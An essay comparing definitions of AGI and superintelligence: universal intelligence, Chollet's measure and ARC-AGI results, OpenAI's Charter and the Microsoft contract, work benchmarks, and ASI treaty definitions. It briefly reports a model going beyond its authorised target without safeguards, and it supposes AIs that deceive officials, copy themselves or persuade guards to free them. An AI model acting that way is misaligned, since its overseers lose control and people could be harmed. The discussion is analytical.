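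The term 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with every extra bit of complexity, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. The weights have to shrink in some way because the sum over infinitely many environments could otherwise be infinite. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the data. An agent that sees 2, 4, 6, 8 and bets on 10 does well under the simplest rule that fits. A more elaborate rule also fits and continues with 34, but betting on 34 adds little to an agent's score because the environment with that rule has a much lower weight.

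*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. It addresses decisions with missing data, where several explanations often fit the evidence and a shorter explanation is not true just because it is shorter.

Nobody can compute the measure exactly. Finding K(μ) means finding the shortest program that reproduces the environment, which requires ruling out every shorter one. Some of those programs never stop, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify all of them. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore call the measure "only asymptotically computable". For a practical test, they drew random programs in a very small programming language, let an agent interact with each for a limited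 time and averaged its rewards. Short programs are drawn more often, so simple environments get more weight without anyone calculating K(μ).

The choice of programming language, or "reference machine", also affects the result. Suppose agent A earns 0.9 in a maze and 0.2 in a card game, while agent B earns 0.2 and 0.9. If one machine needs 2 bits to describe the maze and 5 for the card game, these two environments contribute 0.23 to A's score and 0.08 to B's. On a machine with the lengths reversed, B leads by the same margin. A theorem guarantees that K differs between any two machines by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the environment. That number can be large, though, and each bit doubles the factor by which the weights can differ.

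These problems matter less for a theory than for a public standard. *Universal Intelligence* defines precisely, without reference to people, what makes one agent more general than another. But without a human comparison class, it has no score at which an agent becomes an AGI.

### Chollet's argument

François Chollet, an AI researcher, wanted a definition that testers could use to compare machines with people. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he starts from the premise that developers can make a system skilled at any fixed task by building knowledge of the task into the program, as the makers of Deep Blue did with chess, or by supplying enormous amounts of training data. Either way, the system may become no better at anything else.

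A score on a fixed task does not show how the system acquired its skill, and much of the intelligence involved may have been the developers' own. Chollet, quoted in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), describes intelligence as a process and skill as its output. To measure the process, testers have to account for the prior knowledge and practice that went into it. If two systems reach the same standard in a new board game, one after 50 practice games and the other after 5 million, the first is the better learner, provided neither began with special knowledge of the game.

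The test must also differ from the practice material. If a system has practised on a thousand mazes, solving one more of the same kind is weak evidence that it can learn new tasks. Chollet calls the degree of difference between practice and test "generalisation difficulty". His last premise is that no system is good at learning everything, so a measure has to state which tasks it covers. For human-like general intelligence, he chooses the range of tasks that people can learn, whereas Legg and Hutter include every environment a computer could simulate.

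In simplified form, the resulting definition is the average, over all tasks in the scope, of

(skill reached × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Suppose two systems reach a skill of 80 on a task with a difficulty of 1, and both start with 10 units of prior knowledge. If one needs 10 units of experience and the other 390, they score 4 and 0.2, so the first is twenty times as intelligent on this task. The universal measure also gives fast learners higher scores, since they start collecting rewards earlier, but it does not penalise an agent for having built-in answers. Chollet defines his quantities using the same theory of program length as Legg and Hutter, so nobody can calculate his full formula either. He proposed a benchmark as a practical substitute.

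*On a measure of intelligence*, a dialogue, praises the definition but doubts that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence. For example, an elderly doctor may learn new software slowly but diagnose rare diseases better than anyone else in the hospital, and most people would count that diagnostic skill as intelligence too.

### What each version of ARC-AGI tests

The benchmark, now called ARC-AGI, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Nearly every puzzle has a different rule, and solving them takes only basic knowledge, such as counting, simple geometry and the idea that objects persist. The design is meant to hold the denominator of Chollet's fraction constant, since every solver sees the same few examples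 and needs the same basic knowledge.

ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, kept this format but made the rules harder to infer. Many of its puzzles combine several rules or change how a rule applies depending on context, which defeats programs that try one transformation after another. The best entry in that year's competition solved 24 per cent of the private puzzles at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

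ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the earlier puzzles with simple video games. A player sees a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours and a set of permitted actions, but gets no rules and no stated goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The score depends on how many actions the player needs to complete each level. A score of 100 per cent means completing every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline, so a system that scores 60 per cent has not necessarily won 60 per cent of the games.

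*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists data, time, computation and risk as things the benchmark could have counted, and describes reducing them all to the number of actions as an "opinionated decision". The baseline comes from tests of about 500 members of the public, and is the median number of actions among those who completed each level. This leaves out people who gave up, so the baseline represents the typical successful player, who may be somewhat better than the typical person.

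### Where the scores stand

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best frontier model scored 0.51 per cent. Later that spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78 per cent, and then Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent under ARC Prize's standard conditions and 99.9 per cent with software adapted to OpenAI's models.

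The next table combines the scores in ARC Prize's *Results*, as of late November 2026, with the standard-condition scores that *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported in December.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, adapted software | ARC-AGI-3, standard conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100 | 70.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.7 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5 | 94.2 | 99.1 | Not reported |
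| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5 | 91.3 | 97.5 | 49.8 |

The last two columns differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. With the standard harness, the first Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. With the adapted harness, it always scored at least 96.7 per cent. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which no model has yet done.

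Smaller systems have also improved quickly. In the 2026 competition, which limits computing power and forbids internet access, Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen's winning system scored 91.25 per cent on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The best competition entry on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that reached 75.56 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. The system's agents try short series of actions to test guesses about a game's rules, then record in files which rules they have confirmed and which they have ruled out. The underlying model's weights do not change in response to the test games, so everything it learns about a game is in these files and its working context.

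With the adapted harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. It wrote down each game's mechanics in its own compact notation and used that to plan its moves. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing more actions than people, even after they could finish the games. It observes that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

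These results make part of the comparison by Aguilera Briones out of date, since it included the 2025 competition score of 24 per cent in its evidence on skill acquisition. Anyone repeating the comparison now would need another reason to withhold the AGI label under this approach.

### Experience that the tests leave out

ARC-AGI-3 counts the experience a system gains during a game but not the experience it had beforehand. Large language models have trained on more text than anyone could read in thousands of lifetimes, and all of that training belongs in the denominator of Chollet's fraction. By his definition, Astra could need fewer actions than a person and still be a much less efficient learner.

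In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Mithil Vakde tries to measure what is possible with very little prior experience. A small model trained from scratch on the puzzles alone scored 44 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 but only 7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde considers ARC-AGI still unsolved as a test of learning from little data. By December, according to Faisal, another small model trained from scratch had scored 35.69 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, well below the leading language models.

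Accuracy scores also don't reflect differences in cost. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on all three versions, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. Astra's score of 99.9 per cent cost about $19,000. The human participants received roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

### A test for forecasters

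For forecasters, the main advantage of this approach is that its tests are hard to memorise. ARC Prize keeps some of its games hidden, so a model cannot pass them by recalling answers. Hiding games is better protection than rewording old questions, but a company can still train a model on thousands of similar games. *ARC Prize 2025* links the success of leading models to how much relevant knowledge their training covered, and warns of new forms of contamination.

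Claude Opus 5 illustrates the problem. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed it after ARC-AGI-3's format became public, and could have trained it to explore, plan and recover from mistakes in similar puzzles. On Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzles, Opus 5 only tied with Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3. This suggests that part of the gain was specific to ARC-AGI-3, though it does not show that Anthropic targeted the test. Chollet's premise applies here, since developers may be able to train a model to be good at learning a certain kind of game.

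A forecast also needs to specify the benchmark version and the harness. On 3 September, the question "Has any model scored above 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-3?" could defensibly be answered yes or no. ARC Prize plans a fourth version for early 2027, and Faisal reports that it will test the ability to create new ideas instead of applying known ones. The earlier versions were persuasive largely because ordinary people found them easy. Unless ordinary people can also do the new tasks, a system's failure on them would not show that it falls short of human-level intelligence.

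### A test for regulators

For a regulator, a skill that a model gained from large amounts of training data is as dangerous as any other. A model that learned during training how to break into banks' computer systems, but could never learn anything else, would score very low under Chollet's definition. A law that covered only efficient learners would not apply to it.

GPT-5.6 Sol is fairly close to a real example. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) notes that Sol scored 7.78 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 although it had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. OpenAI later tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what they had permission to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48 per cent of cases when it ran without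 production safeguards, while Astra never did. The test measures how models tend to behave rather than how well they learn, but an inspector who prioritised the best learners would have given Sol low priority.

The example is imperfect because Sol's official score understated its ability to learn. The two settings in OpenAI's title tripled its score by letting the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. Zeng and colleagues got 95.35 per cent on the public games by having it write each game's rules as a program and test the program against what happened. A regulator who relied on a learning test would therefore have to look for the best available harness, or risk underestimating a model's ability to learn.

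Defenders of the approach can reply that Chollet set out to define general intelligence, not danger. Regulators can test separately for known dangerous skills, but such tests cover only the dangers that somebody has thought of, and their results go out of date if a system keeps learning afterward. A model that can work out an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than a person might also work out an unfamiliar industrial control system. Regulators therefore have good reason to measure the ability to learn as well as existing skills.

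The strength of the reply depends on whether success in the games carries over to real systems. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-world situations. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it does not consider Astra's score proof of AGI. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive but expected many problems with open-ended tasks. He thought the key unknown was how robustly Astra could model new situations outside the games.

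## Definitions by economically valuable work

A system that masters unfamiliar games may still be unable to do an accountant's job. Defining AGI by paid work avoids inferring job performance from game performance. In its Charter, first published in April 2018, OpenAI uses the term AGI for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

Paid work is useful as a standard because employers already describe it, price it and judge whether it is good enough, so testers can use existing criteria rather than invent their own for AI. Wages also provide weights for combining different tasks, but these weights are not neutral. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, Rebecca Johnson, an AI governance researcher at the University of Sydney, objects that the definition includes "a value judgement" about which work is economically valuable. For example,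 looking after an elderly parent counts if a nurse does it for a salary but not if a daughter does it unpaid.

In the Charter, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with another safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project comes close to building AGI first. A typical condition would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Applying this condition would require a forecast of when the project's systems will outperform people at most economically valuable work, and two forecasters could disagree by years just because they read "most" differently.

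### What the Charter leaves undecided

"Most" could refer to occupations, workers, hours or wages. In an economy with 60 cleaners who each earn $30,000 and 40 engineers who each earn $90,000, a system that outperforms the engineers but cannot clean covers the work of 40 per cent of workers, who earn 67 per cent of wages. The system is AGI if the definition measures work by wages, but not if it measures work by the number of workers.

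OpenAI's Charter does not limit its definition to cognitive tasks, so read literally, it includes cleaning, nursing and bricklaying. Many people who use the definition exclude such jobs without saying so, which narrows a claim about the whole economy to one about office work. If physical jobs count, whether software without a body could ever qualify depends on how much economically valuable work requires physical labor, and that share depends on how different kinds of work are weighted.

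The required quality of work is also uncertain. "Outperform" means doing better, so a system that drafted contracts exactly as well as a typical lawyer would fall short, even if law firms stopped hiring lawyers. The Charter does not specify which humans the system must outperform. Morris and colleagues read it as requiring the 99th percentile of skilled adults, but one could as easily read it as requiring the median. The Charter also does not limit cost, so a system could qualify even if it were too expensive to replace any workers.

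"Highly autonomous" concerns how much supervision a system needs, but OpenAI's founders have not always included the phrase. In *The OpenAI Mission*, a post announcing the company's new legal structure, Brockman and Sutskever defined AGI as "automated systems" that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A bottling line is automated even though people watch it constantly and decide what it does. A highly autonomous system would presumably have to choose its own steps and notice its own mistakes. If AGI only has to be automated, a system that needed a person to approve each step might qualify.

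The Charter also does not specify which year's work it means. This matters because the set of economically valuable work shifts as AI improves. When machines take over a task, its price usually falls, and people move into work that machines cannot yet do. In 1800 most people in the world worked on the land, and machines now outperform them at much of what they did, though people still operate the machines. A definition that always used current work could keep AGI permanently out of reach, because the work left to people would always be the work that AI did badly. Economists face a similar problem in measuring inflation and deal with it by pricing a fixed basket of goods. The Charter could use the work of 2018 in the same way.

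### Being able, being cheaper and replacing people

The Charter's wording concerns ability, though people often quote it as if it also predicted job losses. An AI system that can do a bookkeeper's work may not be cheaper than the bookkeeper, and even if it is, the firm may keep the bookkeeper for years.

A little arithmetic shows how far apart ability and cost can be. Suppose a freelancer charges $200 for a job. An AI attempt costs $5, and checking it takes $30 of somebody's time. If the attempt fails, the client pays the freelancer after all. With a success rate of *s*, the expected cost of trying the AI first is

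35 + 200 × (1 − *s*)

This is below $200 whenever *s* is above 17.5 per cent, so a system that fails four times in five can still save a little money. Now suppose that the checker misses one failure in ten and that each missed failure costs the client $5,000. The expected cost becomes

35 + 680 × (1 − *s*)

and the system has to succeed about 76 per cent of the time to be worth using. Nothing about the system has changed. The second client simply has more to lose from an error that nobody notices, which is a fair description of tax, medicine and law.

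Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made part of this argument at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026), he said customers should compare prices per task instead of per token (a short piece of text, the unit in which companies bill for AI). An expensive model that finishes a job on the first attempt can cost less than a cheap one that needs dozens of retries. OpenAI puts Astra's cost per completed software task about 57 per cent below its predecessor's. The price of running a model still excludes the costs of checking its work and of undetected errors, which accounted for most of the difference in the example above.

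Whether AI replaces workers also depends on contracts, licensing rules, managers' habits, and customers who want to deal with a person. The term "transformative AI" goes further, because it refers to the effect on the whole economy. Holden Karnofsky of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy introduced it in 2016. His colleague Ajeya Cotra later estimated that a change the size of the industrial revolution would mean world output growing roughly ten times as fast as today, or 20 to 30 per cent a year. At 3 per cent growth the world economy doubles in about 23 years, and at 25 per cent in about three.

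AGI in the Charter's sense and transformative AI could arrive in either order. AGI might come first but barely change economic growth, for example if governments forbade it to practise medicine or law. Or narrow systems that sped up drug discovery, chip design and energy research might transform the economy even though they still couldn't do most jobs. OpenAI allowed for something like this in the Charter, where it expected AI to have "broad societal impact before AGI". A forecaster who treats the two terms as synonyms, or equates the ability to do all jobs with the automation of all labour, is predicting a different event from the one in the question.

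### Testing AI on paid work

GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, is the most direct attempt to test the Charter's idea. It covers 44 occupations that consist mainly of knowledge work, drawn from the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs, such as preparing a legal brief, an engineering design or a nursing care plan. Other experts in the same occupation compare the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which.

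Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results, where graders rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. OpenAI later reported 70.9 per cent for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and 83 per cent for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026.

These figures are impressive, but they do not mean that AI outperforms people at 83 per cent of valuable work. They include ties, in which AI did not outperform people. The designers excluded mainly physical occupations. Each task also comes with clear instructions and the necessary files, whereas people in many jobs spend much of their time finding out what the client wants, noticing that files are missing and getting them from colleagues.

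The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, uses whole projects instead. It contains 240 jobs that freelancers had completed for pay, including product designs, animations, architectural plans and video games. The median project had taken a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best AI agent at launch, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects.

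The two benchmarks came out within about a month of each other, and their best scores were 47.6 and 2.5 per cent. Both scores could be right, because a project fails if any essential part of it fails. For example, a client can't use a beautiful animation if the file is corrupted. If a project has ten essential parts and a system has an independent 70 per cent chance of doing each one acceptably, it completes the whole project less than 3 per cent of the time. The projects also need more kinds of software and files, and early agents handled many of these badly.

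That last obstacle has shrunk since then, so the 2.5 per cent is a poor guide to current systems. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Astra can lay out a circuit board in the design program KiCad, build a 3D city in Unity and make an animated car transmission in FreeCAD and Blender. Freelance design projects require programs of this kind. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reports that Astra scored 72.6 per cent on part of OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary computer programs, and took about 40 minutes per task. The previous model scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes, so the time per task nearly halved, which matters a good deal to an employer.

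### Why test results and adoption diverge

Adoption figures can overstate how much economic work AI does. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says ChatGPT has a billion users and estimates that perhaps a third of Americans use it every week. These figures count someone who asks for a recipe the same as someone who delegates half their job to it. Brockman concedes that people who use a chatbot in place of a search engine may not benefit directly from a more intelligent model. Weekly use could therefore stay flat while test scores rise steeply, and it could also grow quickly without changing anyone's job.

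Workplace use of AI can lag behind test scores for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. Until recently, programmers had to connect the AI to each piece of office software separately, and some software couldn't be connected. Brockman argues that a model able to use a screen, keyboard and mouse removes this bottleneck. He adds that companies still need guardrails, oversight and a record of what the AI has done. Benchmarks don't require these because a model's mistakes on them don't affect anyone.

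Developers also hold capabilities back deliberately. Fried reports that OpenAI delayed Astra to add safety testing, then restricted its strongest cybersecurity abilities to a small group of trusted testers. An adoption survey would show almost no use of those abilities, though OpenAI judged them strong enough to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. The test result is better evidence for a regulator worried about such attacks, although an employment ministry would learn more from payroll data.

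### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For almost seven years, a commercial contract between two companies also used a definition of AGI based on economic work. The stakes were large and both companies could afford excellent lawyers, so the contract's history is about as good a test as anyone is likely to get of using AGI as a contractual trigger.

| Terms | Test for AGI | What depended on it |
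|---|---|---|
| 2019 contract | Almost the Charter's wording | Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's later technology |
| 2023 agreement, as reported | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits | When AGI would count as achieved |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an expert panel verifies it | Revenue payments, exclusive cloud rights and some research rights |
| February 2026 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
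| April 2026 | None in the announced terms | Nothing: payments run to 2030 and the licence to 2032 |

The 2019 contract became public as an exhibit in the *Musk v. Altman* trial. techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes the contract's definition, which differs from the Charter's mainly in referring to "a highly autonomous system" instead of "systems". The singular could have mattered if a collection of specialised programs, such as one for law and another for accounting, together outperformed people at most work but no single program did. OpenAI could have argued that the collection was one system, and Microsoft that it was many.

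Such uncertainty is acceptable in the Charter, which states a mission. In the contract, however, the definition determined when Microsoft would lose access to technology it had paid for, so billions of dollars depended on what counted as "most" work.

The reported profit test was based on investors' returns rather than on what AI can do. According to Willison's account of The Information's report, the 2023 agreement set the threshold at the maximum total profits to which OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. Planning documents disclosed in court are consistent with this. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that in early 2023 Microsoft was aiming for a $92 billion return on about $13 billion, roughly seven times its money. A trigger of about $100 billion would have come at around the point where the investors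 had received what they were promised.

As a definition of AGI, the profit test can produce both false positives and false negatives. A company could earn $100 billion from advertising shown beside a mediocre chatbot, while a system that outperformed people at everything might never earn that much if competitors offered something similar and drove down the price. Applying the test would also have required judgment, because it depended on whether the systems had the "ability" to generate the profits. Someone would have had to predict future sales, and the two companies would have had opposing interests in that prediction.

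In October 2025 the companies brought in the expert panel as judge. This dealt with a conflict of interest, since OpenAI stood to gain from an early verdict, but it left the definition vague. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reports that the companies did not disclose who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant. Even impartial experts can disagree about whether bricklaying counts. Without published criteria, the panel would in effect have written the definition while applying it. This raises the separate question of whether its ruling would have identified a system that was already AGI or made the system AGI by declaring it so.

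The companies also reduced how much the panel could decide. Microsoft's rights to models and products would now last until 2032 whether or not AGI arrived, and its rights to confidential research methods would end in 2030 at the latest. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before AGI was declared, limits on computing power would apply to its models. Engineers can measure computing power during a project, but they would have had to wait for the panel to determine whether they had built AGI.

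During the same period, OpenAI's own leaders were playing down the term. Chief executive Sam Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*. He and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki preferred to aim for a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. That goal is narrower, but it would be no better as a trigger, because they proposed to "define what that means" when the time came.

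On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding and partners, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft issued a joint statement about their partnership. Microsoft's copy includes the assurance that "AGI definition and processes are unchanged". The need for this assurance shows a drawback of such a trigger. A new partner would know from an ordinary expiry date how long Microsoft's rights will last, but here outsiders had to rely on the stability of a definition that the statement did not give.

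Two months later the companies dropped the link between payments and AGI. The April terms also capped OpenAI's total payments and made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive. The profit test had tied AGI to the most that early investors could receive, whereas the cap limits payments directly and requires no definition of intelligence. OpenAI said it made the change for simplicity and "greater predictability".

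This history is strong evidence against using an undefined or privately defined AGI as a trigger for large payments. It is weaker evidence against work-based triggers in general, because the companies had other reasons to renegotiate, including OpenAI's wish to sell through other cloud providers. They could have written a precise, enforceable test, such as winning 60 per cent of blind comparisons on a fixed set of tasks at a lower total cost than people. But neither side would have had much reason to care about that particular number, and a date is even easier to enforce.

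### Brockman's remarks on Astra

By the time OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, could talk about AGI without affecting Microsoft's payments. He ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", and many headlines reported that OpenAI had announced AGI. His other remarks that day were more guarded. Fried quotes him on whether Astra could mark AGI's arrival: "I think it might be about this model." The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that he left the question "up to the reader" before giving his own view that AGI had arrived.

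When someone asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to The New Stack's account, which Siegler quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. He had earlier called it a "gray, fuzzy thing". Brockman was therefore giving a personal opinion rather than a corporate finding. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. That may be too cynical about what Brockman believes, but a declaration with no financial consequences is weaker evidence of AGI than one that an expert panel would have had to confirm.

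Brockman was no more definite in the Stratechery interview, recorded before the launch. He praised Alan Turing for replacing the vague question of whether a machine is intelligent with a test that people could run. But he said that OpenAI had once expected AGI to arrive in a moment that everyone would recognise, and that "it hasn't played out like that at all". He came closest to a criterion when he described a system that can learn from its users and adapt to their needs, which is closer to Chollet's idea of intelligence than to the Charter. Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), summarising the interview in Chinese, reports his view that the last model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI.

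Reporters supplied the missing definition themselves, and their choices differed. Franzen and TechRepublic measured the remarks against the Charter, while The Next Web gave OpenAI's definition as systems that are "generally smarter than humans". The choice affects which objections are relevant. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Such a failure would count against a claim to match all human cognitive abilities, but it would matter little under the Charter because few employers pay for what eight-year-olds can do.

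Whether Astra is AGI under the Charter's wording depends on which work counts and how "most" is measured. If physical work counts and "most" refers to workers or hours, Astra very probably does not qualify, because it is software and much of the world's work is physical. If only computer-based work counts, the question is open and the evidence is incomplete. Astra's results cover software engineering, mathematics, biology and the use of office programs, but TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's launch materials omitted GDPval, the company's own test of economically valuable work. OpenAI therefore launched Astra as a possible AGI without the test result closest to its own definition, although the scores of Astra's predecessors make it unlikely that Astra did badly on the test.

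Even a near-perfect GDPval score would not show that a system is "autonomous", as the Charter requires. Brockman told Stratechery that human judgement, oversight and control must remain "forever", and his colleague Mia Glaese, quoted by Franzen, expects people to direct Astra's work "at a much higher level". These statements are compatible with the Charter if "highly autonomous" means that a system could work alone, whether or not anyone lets it. Testers would then have to run Astra on long, real projects without help and have paying clients judge the results, much as the Remote Labor Index does. If Astra beat professionals on most projects in a broad sample weighted by wages, Brockman would have a good case for AGI in computer-based work.

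## What counts as superintelligence

A system that beat professionals at most computer-based work would still fall short of most definitions of ASI. Some require a system to be better than the best people in practically every field. Others require it to be better than large organised groups, or even than all of humanity working together. A third group of definitions covers any system that could defeat or escape the authorities meant to control it, even if its skills were narrow. In January 2026 a British minister told the House of Lords that the definition was still being debated, according to the transcript on Westminster Brief.

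### Better than the best people

In 1965 I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would dominate all human intellectual activities. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) recounts his prediction that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make. The philosopher Nick Bostrom preferred the word "superintelligence", which he defined in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills, general wisdom and scientific creativity among those fields.

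Bostrom's later wording, quoted in *AI as IA* (2025), requires an intellect to be far better than humans at cognitive work in "virtually all domains of interest". It leaves open how the system works and whether it is conscious. It also drops the reference to the best brains, so readers could take the comparison to be with ordinary people.

The *Statement on Superintelligence* is the best-known recent use of this kind of definition. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, released it on 22 October 2025, and a signatory writing in Asia Times says that hundreds of scientists, leaders and public figures signed it. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The definition appears separately, in an accompanying paragraph about the goals of AI companies.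 Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) use similar words in their proposed national security strategy for the technology.

| Source | Compared with | Range | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | Practically every field | "Much smarter" |
| Bostrom's later wording | Humans | Virtually all domains of interest | "Greatly exceeds" |
| Levels of AGI, top level | All humans | Most cognitive tasks | None stated |
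| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Humans | Nearly all cognitive tasks | "Vastly better" |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | "Significantly" |

"Outperform all humans" can mean outperforming each person individually or outperforming everyone working together. A runner who holds the world record for the mile has outperformed every other person, but would lose to four good runners in a relay. Most work on superintelligence seems to use the first meaning, which sets a far lower standard than the second.

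### Better than organised groups

An every-field definition requires a system to score higher than the best individual on practically every task, while an organised-effort definition requires it to exceed the best score that any organised group could achieve. A group can always leave the work to its best member, so the best group score is never lower than the best individual score. Any system that meets the organised-effort standard therefore meets the every-field standard too, provided that both cover the same tasks and require the same margin.

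A system that outperforms the best individual does not necessarily outperform an organization, and the gap between the two standards depends on the task. A committee is unlikely to write a better sonnet than the best living poet. But no individual could design an airliner, so a system somewhat better than the best individual engineer might still be far less capable of it than an aircraft company.

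*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed version of the organised-effort definition. Its authors, who include Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, work mostly at Google DeepMind. The paper defines ASI as a system that exceeds large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. In its example, an ASI would reliably do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, and would take perhaps a tenth of the time. With 20,000 experts, that means outdoing 200,000 years of expert work in one year.

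Genewein and colleagues allow the imaginary experts only the technology of 2010, because human performance rises as tools improve. Without a cut-off, the experts could in principle build an ASI themselves and use it to solve the problem, so no system could ever beat them.

Genewein and colleagues also considered calling a system superintelligent when adding a large group of people to it no longer improved its results. They rejected this "human obsolescence" test partly because people with good AI tools might keep contributing for a long time, which could raise the threshold considerably. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, extends the comparison to everybody, warning of machines "smarter than all of humanity combined".

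### Able to defeat human authorities

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares and Yudkowsky work, has drafted a treaty against building ASI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines ASI in the treaty text as AI with enough superhuman cognitive ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Its introduction instead defines ASI as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The Sanders–Casar bill also combines two types of definition, since its summary counts a system as ASI if it could disempower humanity, whatever its other abilities.

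This approach has appeal for lawmakers because it names the harm they want to prevent. The Institute for Law & AI observes that regulation usually works better when it focuses on a system's impacts or capabilities rather than its technical form. Scher and colleagues call their definition operational, but nobody could safely run the test. They get round this by presuming that unauthorised AI development is an attempt to build ASI if it exceeds the treaty's limits, chiefly on the computing power used in training. Inspectors would therefore check computing power and would not have to decide whether a system could destroy humanity.

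A system could defeat human authorities without being better than people at everything. An AI that was unmatched at breaking into computers, copying itself and deceiving officials might bring down a government even if it wrote poor legal briefs. If those skills were enough to destroy humanity, it would be ASI under the treaty but not under a definition that requires it to outperform people in every field.

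A system could surpass every research institute at intellectual work but run on a guarded computer with no network connection, answering written questions. It could design a weapon but not build one. It might persuade its guards to connect it, so the example works only if they refuse.

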